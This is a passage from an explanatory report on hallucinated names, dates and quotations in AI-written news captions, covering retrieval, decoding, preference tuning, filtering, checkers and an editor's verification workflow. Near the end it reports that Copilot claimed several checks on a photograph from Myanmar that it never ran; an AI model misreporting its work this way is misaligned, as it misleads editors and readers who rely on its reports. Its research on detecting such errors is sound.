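Retrieval can only find what the collection covers. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) lists this among the main limits of retrieval-based captioning, along with the choice and even the order of the retrieved captions. In news, the people who are hardest to name are often the least covered. A witness or bystander who becomes famous overnight may have no portraits online, while heads of state, whose names are rarely in doubt, have thousands.

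MERGE's developers address this by updating the base. A language model extracts new names from news articles, and a program collects pictures of those people from sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search. This could work well for a newly elected politician. But in the hours after the Bondi Beach attack, it might have stored the false name from the invented article with a picture of Ahmed al Ahmed. Later captions would have repeated the error, with an apparent face match as support.

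Entries that don't match the photograph's date cause a different kind of mistake. A recent portrait may not match a photograph from decades ago because people age, and the stored facts about a person can be out of date or too new. For example, a caption for a 2012 photograph could describe someone by a job they took in 2020.

Adding more portraits fills gaps but also adds look-alikes. Suppose a threshold is so strict that a stranger's face passes it for only one portrait in a million. MERGE's base has about 1.6 million portraits of people from the news datasets. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be:

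1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600,000 ≈ 80%

Real faces are not statistically independent, but a face-matching threshold that is safe for a newspaper's 500 most photographed people may be far too loose for a collection of this size.

A larger collection also puts more people's privacy at risk. MERGE's developers call most of their entries "celebrity-type", but they gathered the names from newspaper datasets, and newspapers also name victims, suspects and private citizens. Anyone with access to such a collection could try to identify a stranger from a snapshot. Keeping only the face vectors and deleting the portraits would not remove this risk. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* shows that vectors alone can be enough to recover a person's name. A newsroom would also face legal questions about consent and biometric data, and the answers differ by country. It could reduce these risks by comparing a face only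 with portraits of people named in the article, but the system would then miss anyone the article doesn't name.

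## Can decoding, training or abstention stop unsupported claims?

Retrieval gives a model information it lacks. Other remedies work without new information, by changing how the model selects each word, retraining it to favor accurate captions, or removing the claims most likely to be wrong. Researchers usually test these remedies on everyday photographs, where the picture alone can show whether a claim is true. Names, dates and quotations in news captions are harder because the picture often can't confirm them.

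### Comparing the model's choices with and without the picture

If a model would write that a banana is yellow whether or not it had the picture, the word probably comes from its language prior. Contrastive decoding uses this idea to correct the model as it writes. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next word twice, once from the full input and once from a degraded one, such as a distorted image or no image. It then combines the two:

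New score = (1 + α) × log p(word | full input) − α × log p(word | degraded input)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the picture shows a blue banana, α is 1 and the model has only two words to choose from. The new score is then the logarithm of p² ÷ q, where p is the probability with the full input and q the probability with the degraded one. The last column rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

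| Word | Picture intact (p) | Picture degraded (q) | p² ÷ q | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 55% | 90% | 0.34 | 14% |
| blue | 45% | 10% | 2.03 | 86% |

Contrastive decoding changes nothing when the picture doesn't affect the choice of word. If a model captioning a photograph of a hearing gives "Tuesday" a probability of 40% both with and without the image, the probability stays at 40%. The method could also make some wrong names more likely. In the edited photograph of Harry Truman with a stranger's face, the scene itself prompts the name. A model might give "Truman" a probability of 60% with the picture and 1% without it, and contrastive decoding would then raise the 60%. These are predictions from the formula, not experimental results.

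Contrastive decoding also becomes less effective as a description gets longer. In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's next-word probabilities changed when they removed the image. The change shrank as the text grew, which is more direct evidence than attention scores that the image matters less late in a description. One reason is that the earlier words already carry much of the image's content. Subtracting one set of probabilities from the other achieves little when they are nearly equal, and this happens late in the description, where hallucinations are most common. In one example, descriptions of a snowy landscape produced with two earlier contrastive methods included a horse and a cow that were not there.

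CRoPS compares the full input with two degraded versions. The first keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention. The second has no image and also lacks the most heavily attended words of the prompt and the text so far. The weight of this second comparison grows as the model writes. Anand and colleagues tested CRoPS on COCO photographs:

| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object, before → after | Recall of real objects, before → after |
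|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0% → 39.5% | 75.0% → 76.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.2% → 38.5% | 76.4% → 75.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4% → 33.2% | 66.3% → 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.2% → 26.9% | 68.1% → 67.4% |

Recall barely moved, so the models did not improve by mentioning less. ClearSight, another method in the same comparison, cut Qwen2-VL's rate much further, to 13.5%, but recall fell to 38.2%. The gains from CRoPS were smaller in the newer models, about a ninth for LLaVA-NeXT and a fifth for Qwen2-VL, compared with almost a third for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The main drawback of CRoPS is that it is slower. A test that took LLaVA-1.5-7B 215 seconds took 652 with CRoPS.

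The prompt in these captioning tests was a one-line request for a detailed description. In news captioning, the prompt also contains an article, which supplies many of the correct names. A comparison that removes only the image favours words that depend on the image, so it could push a model away from correct names in the article. The second comparison in CRoPS also removes important words from the prompt, so it might protect those names, but Anand and colleagues did not test this.

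### Returning to the model's first reading of the picture

Fewer hallucinations might also be possible without degrading the input, if something inside the model distinguishes supported words from invented ones. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the numbers in a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to choose at that point. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, used it on object words in captions. They took the 40 candidates that the last layer rated most likely and added up the probability that each earlier layer gave to them:

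M(layer) = sum of p(word at that layer) over the final 40 candidates

In InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the total from roughly the 20th to the 30th layer was higher on average for words the picture supported than for hallucinated ones. The total covers all 40 candidates, so it measures how early the model narrows its options. The word the model eventually picks may still have been a weak candidate until a late layer.

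Their remedy, Context Embedding Injection (CEI), saves the vector that the last layer produces just before the first word, when the model has processed the picture and the prompt but written nothing. At every later step, it mixes some of that vector into the tenth layer:

New vector = (1 − α) × current vector + α × saved vector

In the static version, α is fixed. In the dynamic version, α rises when the average of M across the layers is low, which is when a hallucination is more likely. For LLaVA-1.5 it can reach 0.25, and it drops to zero once the average reaches 0.55. The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object for 500 COCO photographs:

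| Model | Without CEI | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6% | 32.4% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0% | 26.0% | 26.4% |

The static version did about as well as the dynamic one without using the signal from the earlier layers, so most of the improvement evidently does not depend on that signal. The static version also needs much less computation, with one extra pass through the model per picture, while the dynamic version needs two passes for every token.

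CEI loses a little detail. On AMBER, another benchmark of picture descriptions, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned fell from 50.4% to 48.1% with dynamic CEI. In the other two models it fell by less than a point. On 96 harder questions, dynamic CEI cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 72% to 57% but left LLaVA-NeXT's at 47%. In one published example, CEI changed the first word of a sentence from "There" to "The", and the model then described something real instead of an absent object. Part of the benefit may therefore come from skipping the "There is also" sentences that often end long descriptions.

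Ranking these methods by comparing papers is risky. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses a distorted image, lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share of captions with a hallucinated object from 37.4% to 36.4% in tests by Anand and colleagues, but raised it from 33.0% to 41.6% in tests by Fazli and colleagues. M3ID, which removes the image, cut LLaVA-1.5's share by ten percentage points in the first paper and raised it by one in the second. Each team ran its rivals' methods in its own setup, and the results seem to depend heavily on such choices. CRoPS and CEI produced larger reductions than BRACS, which steers attention towards the image, but that comparison is risky for the same reason.

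All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal vectors. A newsroom that uses a commercial chatbot usually has neither, so only the company that runs the model could apply the methods.

### Training on better and worse captions

Preference tuning changes the model itself, so it adds no cost when the model is in use. The training data are pairs of captions for the same picture, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces this quantity:

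Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here p is a caption's probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between the captions counts. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the human caption, while DPO also gives the model an example of what to avoid. But the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall when the worse caption becomes less likely, even if the better one doesn't become more likely.

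Researchers rarely need people to write the worse captions. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) describes one method in which GPT-4 inserts hallucinations into accurate captions, and another in which an image generator alters objects in the picture so that the caption no longer fits. In *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model generates its own pairs, which target weaknesses in how it processes images. With a similar amount of training data, this method did better on benchmarks than strong methods that rely on human feedback.

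Training can reduce unsupported claims much more than decoding can. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, Lee (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four tuned versions of it on 500 COCO photographs. RLAIF-V learned from feedback from open-source AI models, and CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on the CHAIR metric. CSR used the model's own ratings combined with CLIP's, and HA-DPO used captions with inserted errors.

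| Version | Hallucinated share of object mentions | Recall of real objects | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

RLAIF-V cut the hallucinated share by three quarters, but it also named one fewer kind of object per caption. Word counts would not show this drop, because its captions were slightly longer than the original model's. Longer captions can mention the same objects again, and in these COCO captions, 57% to 65% of object mentions were repeats.

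Lee then asked how much of the improvement the original model could match by stopping sooner. Every caption ends when the model picks a special end token, so adding a constant to that token's score makes the captions shorter. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall fell to RLAIF-V's level. At that point, about 7.7% of its object mentions were hallucinated. Early stopping alone therefore accounts for this share of the gain:

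(14.4 − 7.7) ÷ (14.4 − 3.4) ≈ 61%

Early stopping explained 77% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR, and HA-DPO had no measurable gain left once recall was equal. On a second set of 500 photographs, the figures for the first three were 58%, 61% and 74%. RLAIF-V did better on AMBER, where early stopping explained only 20% of its gain and it mentioned nearly as many real objects as before. So preference tuning can do more than make a model mention fewer things, but on COCO that explains most of the improvement.

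Lee made the tuned models RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more by lowering the end token's score, but this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. The original model's caption still named about half of the objects the tuned models had missed. Lee therefore took the objects that only the original caption named and, for those in which the original model had high confidence, appended sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image." This brought recall to within a point of the original's. It also gave up part of the reduction in hallucination that tuning had achieved, but the hallucination rate, counting each kind of object once per caption, stayed 1.1 to 5.2 points below the original's.

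These results concern one small model from 2023 and COCO's everyday objects. For news, developers could build training pairs by swapping names in journalists' captions, with "Moxie Marlinspike" in the better caption and "Mark Zuckerberg" in the worse one. But if the model cannot tell from the article or the face who is pictured, such a pair would only train it to make a different guess. The better caption would then need to say "a man", so someone would have to check every name against the material the model receives. Captions without unsupported names would score lower on entity recall, and the model might learn to leave out some names that the article supports.

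### Dropping the least certain claims

A filter can remove doubtful claims after the model has written them, without access to its internal numbers. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, built one called ConfLVLM that comes with a statistical guarantee. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the picture.
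2. A language model splits the description into short, separate claims.
3. A program scores how well each claim fits the picture, for example by CLIP similarity.
4. The filter drops every claim that does not score above a threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a new description.

The threshold comes from calibration pictures whose claims already have labels of true or false. For each picture, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. Suppose nine pictures need these thresholds, in order:

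0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.30

To keep at least 80% of future descriptions free of false claims, the filter uses the eighth value, 0.26. If the new picture resembles the other nine, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall at any of the ten places in the order. The chance that it falls in the first eight, where 0.26 is high enough, is 80%. In general, with n calibration pictures and a permitted error rate of α, the filter uses the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is then:

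P(the filtered description contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the scores are poor, because poor scores only make the filter delete more, and an empty description counts as free of error. But the new picture must be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, as it would be if all of them were drawn at random from the same collection. Photographs of a breaking story may differ too much from last year's archive to meet this condition.

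The guarantee applies to the average across all photographs, not to each kind of photograph. Suppose 90% of the photographs show pets, and 95% of their descriptions are correct. The rest show crowds, and 45% of their descriptions are correct. Overall, 90% of the descriptions are correct, which meets the guarantee, even though most descriptions of crowds contain an error.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 500 COCO photographs with a permitted error rate of 10%. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with at least one error fell from 87.8% to 10.2%. The abstract describes this as the error rate of claims, but the detailed results are for whole descriptions. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and on a sample its labels agreed well with those of two people.

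The price was most of the content. The paper's accuracy figures for the filter imply roughly the following for every 100 claims by LLaVA-1.5:

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33 | 67 |
| Removed | 31 | 60 |
| Left | 2 | 7 |

Deleting 91 of every 100 claims at random would have removed about 30 of the 33 false ones, so the CLIP scores helped very little. They look much better in the paper's comparison because its random filter deleted only 10% of claims. For GPT-4o-mini, which made far fewer errors, about 95% of the claims the filter removed were true.

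Users can choose a less strict limit on errors. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Li and colleagues tried a setting that tolerated errors equivalent to one invented object per description. Before filtering, three quarters of the descriptions had ten or more claims; after filtering, half had at least four.

ConfLVLM is one of the few of these remedies whose developers also tested it beyond everyday scenes, on chest X-rays and scanned invoices. The invoice test is the closest to news because the errors included wrong dates and amounts, but the correct ones were printed in the image. In the X-ray test, a claim counted as true only if the doctor's report supported it, which has the same weakness as scoring a caption's names against the journalist's. A filter that relied on CLIP, which cannot judge whether a stranger's name is correct, could meet its guarantee for news captions, but probably only by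 deleting nearly every name.

Hedging a doubtful claim loses less information than deleting it. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, estimate a model's uncertainty from its word probabilities, its attention, the consistency of its repeated answers and its use of words such as "possibly". When a claim is doubtful, their system enlarges parts of the picture that received little attention and asks the model about them. In one example, this corrected a count of parked cars from 12 to 21. If the enlarged view contradicts the claim, the system removes or changes it, and if the view is unclear, the system adds a word such as "may". The system lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate by 9.8 percentage points. Enlarging a face can help the model correct a misread detail, but not name someone it has never learned to recognise. Hedging would also do little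 to improve the system's CHAIR score.

### How often do current models guess?

A filter would have less to remove if models left out what they do not know. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with text questions about facts in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

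The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

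A low rate can mean fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For two models, these figures are enough to work out the approximate split of all answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

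Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered about nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon, but also about 17 more incorrectly. That trade-off may be good for someone who can check each answer, but it is bad for captions because a wrong name does more harm than a missing one.

Companies can reduce guessing without this loss. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate of guessing had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in accuracy. Those figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

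### Declining to name a face

A model's willingness to admit that it doesn't know a legal fact is a poor guide to whether it will name a stranger in an image. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on nearly all the text questions it could not answer, but GPT-5.6 often declined to identify people in *Mandela-Bench*.

A general refusal to identify faces protects private people and prevents wrong names based on a face alone. But it applies however strong the evidence is, so it also withholds the names of presidents and film stars. It can also fail, as when GPT-5.6 gave some names despite being asked only whether a picture was real.

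For news captions, a narrower rule would make more sense. The model could use a name if the article, a badge or a labelled portrait connects it to the person in the picture, but not if the name rests only on the model's memory of a face. This would have ruled out "Mark Zuckerberg" for the photograph of Moxie Marlinspike. It would also have kept Ruth Wilson's name out of the caption for "Constellations", even if the model had recognised her. It would not have stopped "Edward Crabtree", because a published article supported that name.

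## Can the finished text be checked against the image?

Even a cautious model makes some errors, so an editor or another program still has to check the finished text. Checking takes three steps: splitting the text into separate claims, deciding which source could support each one, and comparing the claim with that source. ConfLVLM skips the second step and scores every claim against the picture. A picture can show whether a dog is on a couch or a man is wearing a tie, but not whether the man resigned. Most research on checking covers claims that a picture can confirm or refute.

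### Matching names, places and events to the photograph

In *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the people, places and events named in a news article appear in its photograph. Two programs extract the names from the text. For each name, the model receives the photograph and a question, such as whether the photograph shows London Bridge. The researchers add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes", do the same for "no", and take the answer with the larger total.

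They also tested a version that uses up to 20 reference images per name from Google, Bing and the database Wikidata. The model compares the news photograph with one reference image at a time, and the majority of its answers determines the result. This is easier than MERGE's search for a matching face, because the text already supplies a name and the model only has to confirm or reject it.

The researchers used three datasets. TamperedNews-Ent contains English news, and News400-Ent contains articles from three German websites. For both, a human annotator who could search the web marked which names the photograph really showed. MMG-Ent has 200 pairs of photographs and places, and the researchers used it only without reference images. The table gives average accuracy for four open models with up to 13 billion parameters:

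| Type of name | English news, without → with reference images | German news, without → with reference images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% → 79% | 66% → 77% |
| Places | 80% → 72% | 74% → 67% |
| Events | 73% → 74% | 64% → 81% |

Reference images helped every model check people in both datasets, and the best result was 84%. They helped with events in seven of eight comparisons. They never helped with places, and usually made the answers worse. A city looks different from one street to the next, so a reference picture of Hannover may show a building nowhere near the one in the news photograph. A search for "Liverpool" also returned pictures of the football club. On MMG-Ent, the best model was right about the city 74% of the time, the country 52% and the continent 76%.

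These accuracies are hard to interpret. The English set lists 2,940 people, of whom only 104 are visible in the photographs. If the scores cover all 2,940, a program that always answered "no" would be right 96% of the time. Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting an absent person and rejecting one who is present, although the first error puts a false name in the newspaper and the second only takes up some of an editor's time. The wording of the question affected accuracy too. Without reference images, LLaVA-1.5 judged 68% of people correctly when asked whether the person was "shown", but only 29% when asked whether the image was "consistent with" the person.

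In another test, Tahmasebi and colleagues compared vision-language models with an older system that uses face recognition. Each program scored an article's true names and a set of false ones, and was right if a true name scored highest. When the false names belonged to people of the same country and gender, the older system was right for 93% of the English articles, compared with 79% for InstructBLIP and 78% for LLaVA-1.5. When the test used events instead, and the false event was of the same kind as the true one, the older system was right 75% of the time and the two models 90% and 94%. A newsroom could therefore use a face-recognition program for people and a vision-language model for events, though newer models may have narrowed the gap on faces.

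The text can still be wrong after a model confirms that a name fits the photograph. The model may accept the name because the scene is familiar, as many did with the edited photographs in *Mandela-Bench*. Even a correct match shows only that the person is in the picture, not that the rest of the sentence is true.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextGuard-LVLM*, describe a system that would also check whether a photograph fits an article's tone, theme and logic. Its reported scores are not usable evidence, because the paper's introduction calls them "fabricated yet plausible results". The paper also misreads the earlier study's labels for city, country and continent, and presents the country scores as a test of "Comparing Similar News".

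### Finding errors in visual descriptions

Checking is simpler when every claim is about something visible, but checkers still miss many errors. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people judge sentences that vision-language models wrote about images, as well as pictures that image generators made from text. The annotators labelled about 87,500 sentences correct and 16,800 wrong. The researchers then gave other models one sentence at a time with its image and had them rate the match from 0 to 100.

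The table shows how often a checker rated a correct sentence above a wrong one when each was picked at random from the same captioner's output. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini-3-Pro's captions | Average, eight captioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85% | 81% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
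| GPT-5 | 85% | 72% | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Llama-4-400B | 81% | 72% | 65% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 58% | 56% | 59% | 66% |

Better captioners make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to find. No checker scored above 62% on the captions by Gemini-3-Pro. Models were also poor at checking their own work. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 each did worse than the other on captions they had written themselves. One would expect this if a model that misreads a picture while writing tends to misread it again while checking. A second opinion should therefore come from a different model. Averaging two models' ratings also usually helped.

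The checkers were weakest at judging which way things face and how many there are. They also gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not these were correct, even though they were not given the sentences' positions. Saito and colleagues suggest this may be because opening sentences tend to be general overviews of a kind common in training data.

An imperfect checker can still be useful if it only has to pick the sentences most likely to be correct. When the researchers kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that a smaller version of Llama-4 rated highest, just 5% of those were wrong. This is a good way to collect training data, but a news caption cannot lose four fifths of its content.

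To correct a caption, an editor needs to know which words are wrong. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 screenshots, nature scenes, charts, film stills and posters in captions that averaged more than 200 words. People corrected the captions with as few changes as possible, and a program compared the two versions to find the wrong words. About 26% of the nature captions contained an error, compared with 88% of the film-still captions.

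The researchers also planted errors in the corrected captions. One model changed details, and the researchers discarded any changes that another model spotted without seeing the image, so finding the rest should require looking at it. Even so, the planted errors were far easier to find than the real ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best F1 for marking the wrong words on planted errors, at 66%, but scored only 12% on real ones. The best score on real errors was 13%, by Qwen3.5-397B.

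A likely reason is that real errors occur where the picture is hard to read, and the checker has the same difficulty. Expectations can also mislead the checker. One caption listed a Safari icon in the row of icons on a Mac's screen. The icon is normally there but was missing from this screenshot, and most models did not flag the error.

Gemini-3-Pro found 40% of the wrong words that came from misread lettering, but only 9% of those about where things are in relation to each other. That weakness matters for news captions that name people "from left". MERGE made this kind of error when its caption for the fashion photograph swapped two designers.

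Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report similar difficulties in a competition among 27 teams. The teams worked with the texts in four languages that Mickus and colleagues had collected. Their systems had to mark the wrong characters in each text and give each error one of the dataset's five labels. One of the scores measures overlap:

Overlap = characters marked by both system and annotators ÷ characters marked by either

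If the annotators and the system each mark 20 characters and 10 of those are the same, the overlap is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The best system averaged 51% across the four languages. Systems scored 100% on a text when neither they nor the annotators marked anything. The systems marked nothing in 31% to 46% of texts, depending on the language, while the annotators marked nothing in 16% to 26%, so the systems must have left many texts with errors unmarked.

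The ranking of the teams was also uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the English test items, the winning team placed anywhere from first to tenth in 95% of the samples.

Both projects tested whether deliberate errors can replace real ones, which are slow and expensive to label. In *DetailVerifyBench*, models ranked in much the same order on deliberate and real errors, with a correlation of 0.86. In the competition, the correlation between rankings on human-written errors and on randomly chosen model outputs ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. Deliberate errors can help to choose between checkers, but a checker that finds two thirds of them may find a much smaller share of the errors in real captions.

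### Warning signs inside the model

Some detectors check the captioning model's computations for signs of error. This takes little extra computation because the model has already run them to write the caption. But NAME-Bench showed that these detectors often flag words that make no claim, and some detectors barely use the image.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs. Two use the model's word probabilities. Others compare the model's internal vectors for a word with those for parts of the image, or measure its attention. The best detector, SVAR, had an average AUROC of 81.3% across six captioning models. Dividing a word's position by the length of the caption, which uses neither the image nor the word itself, scored 80.5%.

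To test whether the detectors relied on an object's position in the caption, the researchers took objects mentioned late in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B and deleted all the sentences before them. This moved the objects earlier but also removed information. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with filler unrelated to the picture, so the objects stayed in about the same place. By comparing the two versions, they estimated that position accounted for 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall for PAS, which measures attention to the caption's earlier words. The figure was about 20% for Contextual Lens, which compares vectors.

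The next test replaced the photographs with a blank grey image but kept the captions. SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before, although a detector that depends on the picture should fail this test. Both detectors fell close to chance when the prompt told the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved many hallucinations to the start of the caption.

News captions often open with a name, so a detector that treats early words as safe would tend to accept "Mark Zuckerberg" at the start of the caption for the photograph of Moxie Marlinspike. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how such detectors handle objects.

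The detectors fail in different ways. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined all seven detectors with word position reached an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for position alone. The two detectors that use only word probabilities were the weakest on average, but they still added useful information.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict an error before the model writes anything. After the model reads the image and the question, a small neural network called a probe takes as input the model's vector at the last token of the question. The researchers trained probes on 10,000 image-question pairs, using GPT-4's judgments of whether each model's answer contained a hallucination. For seven of eight open models, the probe had an AUROC of about 90% or more.

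A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when most answers are right. Gemma-3-12B hallucinated in about 11% of its answers. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, its probe would do roughly the following in every 1,000 answers:

| | Probe raises an alarm | Probe stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contains a hallucination | 78 | 32 |
| Answer contains none | 58 | 832 |

This could be good enough for sending risky questions to a stronger model, since the probe itself takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds. It would be less useful for deciding when to refuse to answer, because more than 40% of the refusals would be unnecessary.

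The probe may also be learning which kinds of question are hard instead of detecting a problem with a particular picture. The researchers randomly split questions from six existing benchmarks into training and test sets, so both sets contained questions from the same benchmarks. In three of the models, the probe already scored 86% at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little to combine the image with the question. Scores within most categories were also lower than the overall average. The average was only 69% for questions about celebrities, landmarks and similar knowledge, the category closest to naming people in the news.

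HALP is also limited for captions because it gives each answer a single risk score. That made sense for its test questions, two thirds of which had yes-or-no answers. But a caption contains several claims, and an editor cannot tell from one score whether to check the name, the date or the quotation.

### One caption on an editor's desk

Suppose a model writes this caption for an agency photograph of a woman at a microphone: "Dana Ruiz, leader of the Harbour Workers' Union, speaks outside the courthouse in Portville on Tuesday after a judge blocked a strike because of safety fears. 'We will appeal,' she said." The people and events are made up. An editor could divide the caption as follows:

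| Claim | What the photograph can show | Where to look for support |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is Dana Ruiz | A face to compare with labelled portraits | Agency caption or photographer |
| She leads the union | At most a badge or banner | Article or union |
| She is speaking outside a courthouse | Yes, if the microphone and building are clear | Photograph |
| This is Portville, on Tuesday | The place, if there is a sign or landmark | Agency caption |
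| A judge blocked the strike | Nothing | Court order or article |
| The reason was safety | Nothing | The judge's stated reasons |
| "We will appeal" | Nothing | Recording or reporter's notes |

The editor should first ask where the name Ruiz came from. If it came from the agency caption, the editor can ask the agency about it and compare the woman with a portrait of Ruiz. If only the article mentions Ruiz, it would be a mistake to assume that she is the woman at the microphone. *Transform and Tell* made this mistake with Ms. Takato and the nursery teacher. If nothing connects the name to the woman, the caption should read "a woman speaks outside the courthouse" until someone reaches the photographer.

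The editor also has to open each source rather than rely on a model's claim to have checked it. Copilot reported several checks on the photograph from Myanmar that it had never run. Two models that give the same answer count as only one source if both relied on the same article. A related picture can't replace the agency's own caption, because it may show a different event. In NewsRECON, fewer than half of the articles matched to a photograph by place and approximate date were about the same event.

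This kind of checking takes time. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each accurate caption and 17 yuan for each one with errors, and the annotators only had to compare the text with the image. A news caption is shorter, but the editor can't check three of the seven claims in the Ruiz caption against the photograph and has to look for evidence elsewhere.

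### Why a matching picture cannot verify a quotation or a cause

The photograph of Ruiz fits "We will appeal", but it fits "We will not appeal" just as well. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two claims, makes the problem precise. For two possible quotations A and B:

P(A given photo) ÷ P(B given photo) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(photo given A) ÷ P(photo given B)]

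If the photograph would look the same whichever sentence she said, the last ratio is 1, and seeing the photograph doesn't change the odds. If a checking model still rates one quotation higher, that is because the quotation sounds more likely, the same language prior that leads captioners to invent details. This prior can be a poor guide to which sentence is correct. In *HalDec-Bench*, Llama-4 gave wrong sentences a higher probability on average than correct ones, even when the researchers paired the sentences with an unrelated image.

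A photograph can sometimes be evidence against a claimed cause. A picture of a dry street, for example, makes it less likely that a flood closed the road that day. But smoke over a warehouse fits both arson and an electrical fault, and a picture of Ruiz outside the courthouse would look the same whether the judge cited safety or a missed deadline.

High scores on the tests of visual descriptions therefore do not show that a checker can handle such claims. Saito and colleagues left out sentences that annotators could not judge from the image, such as those about smell or wind. Wang and colleagues designed their prompts to produce only details verifiable in the picture. In the SHROOM-Visions data, even an accurate quotation would count as an error because no one could verify it from the image.

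A program can check some quotations without the picture by searching for the exact words in the article or a transcript. It also has to confirm who said them, and someone still has to check that the speaker is the person in the photograph.
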